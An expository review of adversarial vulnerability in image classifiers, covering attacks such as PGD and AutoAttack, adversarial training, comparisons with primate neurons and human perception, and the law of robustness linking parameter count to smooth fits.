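# Network size, redundancy and representational capacity as causes of adversarial vulnerability in artificial vision

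## What adversarial examples are and what size and redundancy could have to do with them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, even though its true class has not changed. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers first found the effect in image classifiers, and Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, list the same weakness in systems that detect objects, outline them or track them through video.

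These changes do not seem to fool people, and a brain has vastly more neurons and connections than an image classifier has units and weights. Perhaps the networks are fooled because they are too small, lack the brain's duplicated pathways, or have too little room for all the features they must encode.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A 28 by 28 greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, becomes a list of 784 numbers. A 32 by 32 colour picture from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as frog and truck, becomes 3,072. A photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, becomes 150,528 at the usual crop of 224 by 224.

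The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer outputs a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and the network's other parameters, together written θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives image x a low probability of belonging to its correct class y. Training uses the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which to nudge each weight. The same calculation can give the direction in which to nudge each pixel to increase the loss, and most attacks need only this information.

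### The budget, the attack and the measurement

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define the attacker's task. Given an image x that the network classifies correctly, the attacker must find another valid image z, no further than ε from x, for which some wrong class has the highest score. The meaning of ε, called the perturbation budget, depends on how distance is measured. Under the L∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

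The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.5 in L2. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 2.3 steps, but an attacker may also concentrate it on a few pixels. For ImageNet the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. Both norms only roughly capture whether two images look the same to a person, and researchers use them largely because they are easy to compute with.

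The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. For an L∞ budget it repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) ]

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Taking its sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π pulls back any value outside the budget or the valid range. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 during training and 20 in their hardest test. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the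 final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse perturbations, though it does not rule out rare ones.

PGD can still fail, and when it does the network looks safer than it is. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it changes no prediction. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

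Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might cause more errors. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 defended networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and one MNIST defence fell from 64% to zero. A bigger or more redundant network may likewise score well only because the attack on it was weak.

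The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this loss low on average (E, over images and their labels). In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after standard training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the 20-step attack.

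Results have improved considerably since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks by AutoAttack score. The best CIFAR-10 entry at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. About a quarter of the test images are therefore still misclassified under attack, on a ten-class problem that standard networks solve almost perfectly. Defenses also reduce clean accuracy, which across the CIFAR-10 entries at this budget was on average 7.6 points below that of the same or a closely related architecture after standard training.

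### Why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect by searching for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image on every network they tried. For example, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled assorted photographs "ostrich" after invisible changes. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals.

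Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler account, which starts from a model with no hidden layers at all. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixels, s(x) = w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes it to w · x + w · η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, each pixel can contribute at most ε|wᵢ| to the shift, and it does so when its change has the same sign as its weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

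ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

that is, ε times the L1 norm of the weights. If the weights have average magnitude m, this equals εmn. (In a choice between two classes, w is the difference between their weight vectors, and the prediction flips once the shift exceeds the lead of the correct class.)

In the table, ε = 8/255 and every weight has magnitude 0.01. For comparison, the table also gives the typical shift when each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, so that most of the contributions cancel.

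| Image | Input values n | Worst-case shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 784 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

Each pixel changes by no more in the large image than in the small one, but the worst-case shift is 192 times as large. The example somewhat overstates the effect because it holds the weights fixed. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, as they might in a sensibly scaled model, the factor drops from 192 to 14. Whether real networks become more vulnerable as images grow is a separate dispute.

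Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close to linear because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and so are easy to train. If so, a single step along the sign of the gradient, η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L), should greatly increase a network's error, and it does. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this "fast gradient sign method" raised a multilayer network's error to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, they showed a misclassification from a change no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On this view, adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets, because any large enough step in the right direction causes an error. Different networks fail on the same examples because networks trained on similar data learn similar directions.

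The linear account is accurate for small perturbation budgets, where the one-step attack and PGD find nearly the same perturbations, but it is incomplete for larger ones. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only against the one-step attack had no resistance to PGD at larger budgets, so the loss must curve considerably within the permitted region.

It also allows for the possibility that size matters. A linear model cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images, but a network with enough hidden units can in principle, because it can approximate any continuous function. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that nothing in standard training favors such a function. A fragile network might therefore lack the capacity to be robust, or it might have enough capacity but the wrong training objective.

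### Parameters, dimensions and duplicates

"A bigger network" can mean at least three things: more parameters, more dimensions in which to represent features, or more copies of the same units and pathways. Arguments about robustness often switch between these meanings, but the three don't always increase together. Inserting an extra layer of 512 units after a layer of 512 adds 262,144 weights but no width. Running twelve identical copies of a network side by side multiplies the parameters by twelve but adds no new features. A network can also have many parameters and still be narrow at a critical point. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from just 512 numbers.

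The argument that robustness requires more parameters is geometric. A straight line that separates two classes of points may still cut through some of the squares of half-width ε drawn around those points, and a boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs a more flexible function than accurate classification does. If so, a network can be large enough to classify clean images but too small to classify attacked ones, and robust accuracy should rise with parameter count under adversarial training. A stronger claim is that ordinary networks are fragile because they are small. If that is true, enlarging them should help even under standard training, which uses no attacked images.

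A layer with d units has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that encodes more than d features in it must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one feature then disturbs the readout of others. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. If it were the main cause, widening the narrowest layer should reduce vulnerability even at a constant parameter count, whereas adding depth should do little. The perturbations that attackers find should also follow the pattern of overlaps.

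Some researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to too little redundancy, others to too much. If networks have too little, adding parallel units should make them more robust and deleting units should make them less robust. If they have too much, many units pass on the same disturbance and its effects add up, so pruning should help. Exact copies can't test either claim, because the average of twelve identical networks gives the same output as one of them for every possible image and therefore has the same adversarial examples. Any effect of redundancy on robustness must come from differences between the copies.

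Much of the appeal of these ideas comes from comparison with the brain. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a general belief that imitating primate vision will bring robustness, though they doubt it. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) describes a similar intuition among engineers concerned with hardware faults, that a large network, being roughly like a brain, has spare capacity and so tolerates faults automatically. It also reports contrary findings, including an experiment in which pruning a network did not significantly reduce its fault tolerance. Even for hardware faults, spare capacity may not be the same as redundancy.

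### Random failure and worst-case input

Redundancy has long worked well against random failure. The classic treatment is von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). Suppose three identical machines receive the same information and a vote-counter takes the majority answer. If each machine errs with probability η, the errors are independent and the vote-counter is perfect, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. An error rate of 1 in 100 falls to about 3 in 10,000. Neural networks can benefit in a similar way. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) bounds the output error when a small random subset of neurons stops working, and presents an algorithm that achieves fault tolerance with a reasonable number of neurons.

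Von Neumann's formula depends on the copies failing independently, and with an adversarial example they don't. The disturbance is in the image, not the network, and every copy gets the same image. Identical copies therefore all make the same mistake, and the majority is wrong exactly as often as a single machine. Worst-case faults differ from random ones even when they occur inside the network. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) distinguishes a neuron that crashes, and so outputs zero, from one that may output anything. If there is no limit on the values neurons can transmit, no network can tolerate even one neuron of the second kind.

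Classifiers also tolerate random changes to the image itself much better than worst-case ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier withstands random noise about √d times as large, in L2 norm, as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image). *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this difference on MNIST. Noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. So even if a brain copes well with dying neurons and grainy images, it may not cope with adversarial attacks.

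Copies that differ could in principle be more robust than identical ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with twelve MNIST networks, each trained from a different random seed. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when they computed the perturbation against all twelve networks, no better than the 89.4% of a single network. The ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the images when they computed the perturbation against just one member.

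## How robust people and primate neurons are

People seem to ignore perturbations that make a standard network misclassify almost every image. The size of this difference depends on whether one measures a neuron's response or a person's answer, and on how well the attack fits its target. Researchers cannot access a brain's weights, so every figure for biological robustness comes from an attack they designed on something other than the brain.

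### Attacks on neurons in monkey cortex

Guo and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement. They attacked neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate object-recognition pathway, which corresponds loosely to the layer of a network just before the class scores. Through implanted electrodes they worked with 21 recording sites, each of which picks up the combined spikes of several neighbouring neurons. They defined the sensitivity of site i as

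sᵢ(ε) = E [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ) | ] / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the site's response to image x, E is the average over images, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean images. A sensitivity of 1 means the worst perturbation within the budget typically moves the response by one standard deviation. Dividing by σᵢ removes the units, so the same formula works for neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, and for artificial units, whose outputs have an arbitrary scale.

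Finding the perturbation that changes a neuron's response most requires gradients, which can't be computed from the neuron directly. Guo and colleagues instead computed them from a model of the neurons, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added layer that predicted the responses of the 21 recording sites. They ran PGD on the model to find, for each site and image, the perturbation with the largest predicted effect. They then showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, recorded the responses, and retrained the model on them before the next session. Between the second day and the sixth, the last day of the experiment, the measured effect of the smallest perturbations (ε = 1) grew 2.7-fold.

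On the last day, the IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50. But the units of two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 have the same layers and number of parameters, so changing the training alone was enough to close the gap with the monkey at the level of single units.

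The attacks could also override a site's normal category preference. Guo and colleagues identified the ImageNet categories that drove each site most and least, then perturbed images from the least preferred category. An L2 budget of roughly 2.5 to 4 was enough, on average, to raise the response to the level of the preferred category. At a budget of 10, the perturbed images drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean images of the preferred category. The perturbed images usually did not look like members of the preferred category. Even a budget of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning a single black pixel white (1.73), measurably affected the neurons. People told clean and perturbed images apart at that budget 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

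The sensitivities measured for the neurons are lower bounds. The perturbations were optimized against the stand-in, and they were still getting stronger as the stand-in improved. The researchers also chose an averaging method that errs on the low side, because noise in the recordings would otherwise look like sensitivity. They had full access to the artificial units and kept the best of 100 attacks on each. The finding that IT sites are at least as sensitive as adversarially trained units is therefore fairly secure, at least for these sites in this monkey, but a better attack on the neurons could reduce their tenfold advantage over a standard network.

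Perception may be robust even if individual sites are sensitive. To resolve the apparent paradox, Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate object recognition is less robust than people assume, or some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, across the IT population or in a later area that receives its output. An attack that greatly changes one site's response may barely affect a decision that draws on thousands of sites. Other sites that carry the same information could also outweigh the disturbed one, but, as with von Neumann's machines, only if the attack doesn't disturb them too.

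Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed that nearly invisible image perturbations can shift the joint response of a small group of IT sites. On one day they recorded responses to natural images from typically ten sites. Overnight they fitted a network model to those responses and used it to design perturbations for new images, which they showed to the animal the next day. Each perturbation was meant to shift the group's response in a chosen direction while changing it as little as possible in all others. Across four experiments in three monkeys, the typical shift in the chosen direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unwanted shift on a single image. According to the model, each perturbation had to be designed for its own image, because adding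 any fixed pattern to every image would have no net effect. The model overestimated how far the neurons' responses would shift.

Ten sites are a tiny part of IT, and the researchers were not trying to change what the monkeys recognised. But any error-correcting mechanism would have to handle coordinated changes as well as isolated ones.

### Perturbed images shown to people

Experiments on people also have to use perturbations computed on networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed each perturbation against ten networks together, because a perturbation that works on many networks is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Their 38 subjects saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds,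 followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). Such brief viewing limits feedback processing in the brain and makes people err even on clean images, so small effects become measurable. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

A perturbation that large could cause errors just by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its overall statistics but breaks its match with the image. On two networks outside the original ten, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions. For the cat and dog images, 29 of 35 subjects were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate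 on attacked images than on flipped ones. In another test, subjects had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an airplane perturbed towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They picked the target class more often than chance for all three pairs, so the perturbations carried some information about that class.

The effect was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of subjects, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the attack than with the flipped control. In a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Some of that difference may be because the perturbation covers useful parts of the image that the flipped version leaves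 visible.

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with unlimited viewing time and smaller perturbation limits, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, each with about 390 participants. Participants compared two versions of the same picture instead of naming an object. In one experiment, they chose which version of a cat picture looked more like a cat, when one had been perturbed to raise a network's confidence in "cat" and the other to lower it. Another experiment paired a perturbation towards a wrong class with a mirror image of that perturbation. In the third, the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes, so participants might have to say which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. This rules out the explanation that people simply pick the more distorted picture, because answers about the same pair changed with the question.

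Averaged over budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. The bias grew with the budget but was reliable even at 2 steps. At that budget, in the experiment with two wrong classes, people made the choice the attack was designed to produce on 52% of trials, while a network not used to design the perturbations did so on 85.3%. People therefore pick up some of the same signal, but very weakly. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify single perturbed images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

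Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by changing the network used to generate the perturbations. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected the answers at any L2 budget up to 30. With perturbations of budget 30 from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category.

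These perturbations could also steer people towards a chosen category. At the same budget, people picked the attacker's category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph from the target category within the same budget did not steer them. The attack worked almost as well on arbitrary pictures from the internet (55%). Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often perturbations disrupted the original category, so hurried viewing does not explain the effect.

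For a fair comparison with people, who were not attacked directly, Gaziv and colleagues tested the same images on a second adversarially trained network that was not attacked directly either. It differed from the first only in its random seed. Disrupting people as much as this network took a perturbation about twice as large. This gap is much smaller than the one between people and standard networks, and again the network's size had not changed.

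A budget of 30 is large, however. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes every value by about 20 brightness steps, five times the usual ImageNet limit. Guo and colleagues point out that above an L2 budget of about 20, pasting in another object can change people's answers. An adversarial example must also keep its true class. If most people who look at a perturbed picture of a frog call it a dog, it may have become a picture of a dog. The experiment shows that the boundaries between human categories lie much closer to ordinary photographs than random noise would suggest, but it is less clear that people were mistaken when their answers changed.

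### Do people have adversarial examples?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that nobody has found a true adversarial example for people, and that one probably does not exist. They apply the machine-learning definition strictly, so an attacker must be able to make a tiny change to any image and have it mistaken for any chosen wrong class. Hard photographs, ambiguous drawings and visual illusions do not qualify, because they depend on particular images.

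In their example, a standard ResNet-50 labels a photograph of bananas a crocodile after an attack that changes no pixel value by more than 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 of 255 steps. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile. They argue that people rely heavily on shape, and that tiny changes to pixel values cannot significantly alter an object's outline.

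Wichmann and Geirhos object to treating Elsayed and colleagues' result as evidence of human adversarial examples. The subjects were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, the pairs of classes were easy to confuse, and the images extended well into peripheral vision, where sight is less sharp. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect, but the resulting data reveal little about normal recognition.

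The later experiments meet some of these objections, but none meets them all. Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used perturbations as small as 2 steps, just under the limit in the conjecture. But their participants were making relative judgements, and choosing the more cat-like omelette 52% of the time is a much weaker effect than mistaking an omelette for a cat. Gaziv and colleagues got people to choose the wrong category from nine options, but they allowed perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30, nearly eight times the largest that the 1% limit allows.

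On the published evidence, Wichmann and Geirhos are right that nobody has produced a human adversarial example in their sense. They concede that whether one exists is strictly unknown. They would accept a demonstration in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking straight at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with the same 1% limit.

Researchers cannot run a white-box attack on a person. A human brain gives no gradients, and its answers vary from trial to trial and depend on what the person has just seen. Researchers therefore attack a model and hope that the perturbation transfers. Weak attacks have made many defended networks look more robust than they were, and there are signs of the same problem here. People seemed almost immune to perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 within a budget of 30, but perturbations from an adversarially trained one showed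 that they were not. In monkeys, the measured sensitivity of the neurons rose as the stand-in model improved.

The conjecture may well hold at a limit as strict as 1%, but its only support so far is an argument about shape and the failure of attacks that were not designed to fool a human brain. People are clearly far more robust than standard networks to every perturbation that researchers have tried on both. No one knows how people would do against an attack fitted to them as well as PGD is fitted to a network, so comparing their scores with a network's robust accuracy is biased in people's favor.

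### Do robust networks resemble primate vision?

If adversarial training makes networks about as robust as IT sites, it might do so by giving them the same features primates use. The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on how networks and primates are compared.

The most favourable results concern the directions in which a small change to an image has the most effect, which McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) call local coding axes in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. They used brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, and studied three regions of visual cortex that respond selectively to faces, bodies and scenes. For each of 14 networks, and for several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, they fitted a linear readout to predict the brain responses from the network's features, then ran adversarial attacks on the predictions.

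The models predicted the scans about equally well but differed greatly in robustness. Perturbations within an L2 budget of 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not detect, changed the predictions of standard models a lot and those of adversarially trained models much less. A perturbation designed for one standard model had little effect on another, so models that predict the brain equally well can still depend on quite different features. Perturbations designed for adversarially trained models transferred better, especially to other adversarially trained models. They were also visually interpretable at a larger budget, where those designed to raise the predicted response of the face region made the image more face-like.

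McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as evidence that adversarially trained models capture the brain's own axes. But they did not show any of the perturbed images to a person in a scanner, so their results establish only agreement among models and with the known preferences of each region. The recordings from monkey IT support the claim more directly, because there the perturbations changed the responses of real neurons.

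Comparing how brains and networks sort ordinary, unattacked images gives a different result. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight classes. The recordings included 100 neurons from each monkey, taken from IT and from V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of responses that best separates the two. This gives each image a single number, its decision variable, which measures how strongly the neurons' responses indicate "car" rather than "plane". They did the same with the last hidden layer of each network and correlated the numbers image by image, with a correction for noise. A high correlation means that the same cars produce plane-like responses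 in both systems.

| Comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more like each other but no more like the monkeys. Among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The agreement of 0.57 between the two monkeys could change with a larger sample, but the networks are far below it.

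This conflicts with studies that measure how well a network's features predict neural responses. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) presents a new model that predicts responses in three visual areas about as well as an adversarially trained baseline, and better than a network with standard supervised training. By that measure, adversarial training seems to help. However, a prediction score allows the researcher to reweight the network's features to fit each neuron and counts all of the neuron's variation, whereas Qian and colleagues look only at the part that separates the classes. A network's features could therefore predict neurons well even if the network weighs them differently when distinguishing a car from a plane.

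Human judgements are also evidence against a close match. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and another label it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

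On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given answer. A single network could still have stood out, but none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored about 86%.

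A fairer estimate of the general gap comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Larger networks in this group tended to be more robust, but agreement with people was not significantly related to the number of parameters or to accuracy on clean or attacked images.

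The four original networks also did better, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on pictures designed to make other pairs of networks disagree. Targeting a network directly therefore exposes faults specific to that network. People have never been targeted this way, and Reznik and colleagues accept that individuals might have hidden faults of their own.

They reconcile their result with the earlier successes by noting that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of the training images. Further out, the training does not determine whether the network separates two classes where people would. Perturbations can still transfer to people and monkeys if the network matches them only partially. This explanation is plausible but does not fit all the evidence. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with a perturbation limit ten times the one used in training, so the shared directions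 must extend some way beyond the region that training controls. Distance from natural images also does not easily explain the low correlations with the monkeys, which came from unattacked pictures of everyday objects.

The choice of norm may explain part of the conflict. The perturbations that steered people's answers so well came from networks trained with an L2 budget, and Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from networks trained with an L∞ budget were significantly less effective. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks built to resist L∞ attacks, and they leave open whether their result holds for other kinds of robustness.

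## How many parameters a smooth fit to the data requires

If networks are fragile because they are small, there should be a size below which no training method can make them robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived such a threshold. They proved that a function that fits noisy data closely and also changes slowly needs far more parameters than one that only fits the data.

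### The law of robustness

The theorem measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit change of input. A perturbation of L2 size ε can move the output by at most Lε. If L is 2 and a network scores frogs at +1 and trucks at −1, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can bring a frog's score down to zero.

A network needs few parameters to fit data if the fit does not have to be smooth. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) found that standard image networks easily fit training images with random labels, and showed that a two-layer network can fit any set of n points once it has more than n parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) cites constructions that need only about √n parameters. However, networks with moderate weights and a fixed number of layers need at least on the order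 of n parameters to fit noisy labels.

Bubeck and Sellke consider n training pairs. Each input x consists of d numbers, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, and each label y lies between −1 and 1. The labels are partly noise, and σ² is the average variance of y that remains once x is known. No function can predict this noise on new data, so a function whose training error is below σ² has memorised some of it. With high probability, every function f in a class with p parameters that satisfies

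(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − τ

for some margin τ > 0 also satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ (τ/σ) √(nd/p)

With one parameter per training point (p = n), L is at least about √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. For L to be about 1, p must be of order nd. A smooth fit therefore needs about d times as many parameters as a fit that need not be smooth.

A simple construction shows that the bound is essentially the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost all at least 1 apart, so one can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training point and add the bumps up. This function fits every label with L of order 1, and storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. Projecting the points onto p/n dimensions first saves parameters but brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of √(nd/p), which matches the bound.

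### Why a small class of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof relies on a property of the input distribution called isoperimetry. A distribution has it, with constant c, if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −d t² / (2cL²) )

for every t ≥ 0. In words, a slowly changing function of many variables takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, at most about one input in two million gives a value more than 0.1 from the average. With L = 55 the formula allows deviations of that size on every input. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

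Suppose each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a function is chosen before anyone sees the data. To fit the data, it must equal +1 on about half of the training points and −1 on the rest. But its values cluster around their average, so for at least one of the two labels, the probability that the function reaches that label at a random point is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About n/2 independent training points have that label, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

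A network can choose among many functions. If there are N of them, the probability that at least one fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a step known as a union bound:

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² )

This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L².

Networks with adjustable weights form an infinite class, so N counts a finite set of networks that approximates the class. If the weights are bounded, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly, a fine grid of weight settings includes a close approximation to every network. With p weights and k grid values for each, N = kᵖ and log N = p log k. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of candidate functions by k, while each extra data point multiplies every candidate's chance of fitting by about exp(−d/L²). The two effects balance when p is about nd/L², so L ≈ √(nd/p).

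The full proof also covers approximate fits. A function's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise in the labels, and isoperimetry makes this correlation just as unlikely as an exact fit for any single smooth function.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. The usual ImageNet task has 1.28 million training images of 150,528 values each, so nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. The table compares these estimates, which leave out constants and the noise factor, with the sizes of some common networks. WideResNets are wider versions of ResNet that researchers often use for adversarial training.

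| Network | Dataset | Parameters p | nd/p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 11 million | 14 | 3.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 36.5 million | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 267 million | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26 million | 7,500 | 87 |
| Any network of this size | ImageNet | 1 billion | 190 | 14 |

On CIFAR-10, then, ordinary networks have either enough parameters for a smooth fit or too few by only a small factor. Yet after standard training their robust accuracy is typically about 0%. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. A network whose L must be at least 2 may have an L in the thousands, and standard training does nothing to prevent that.

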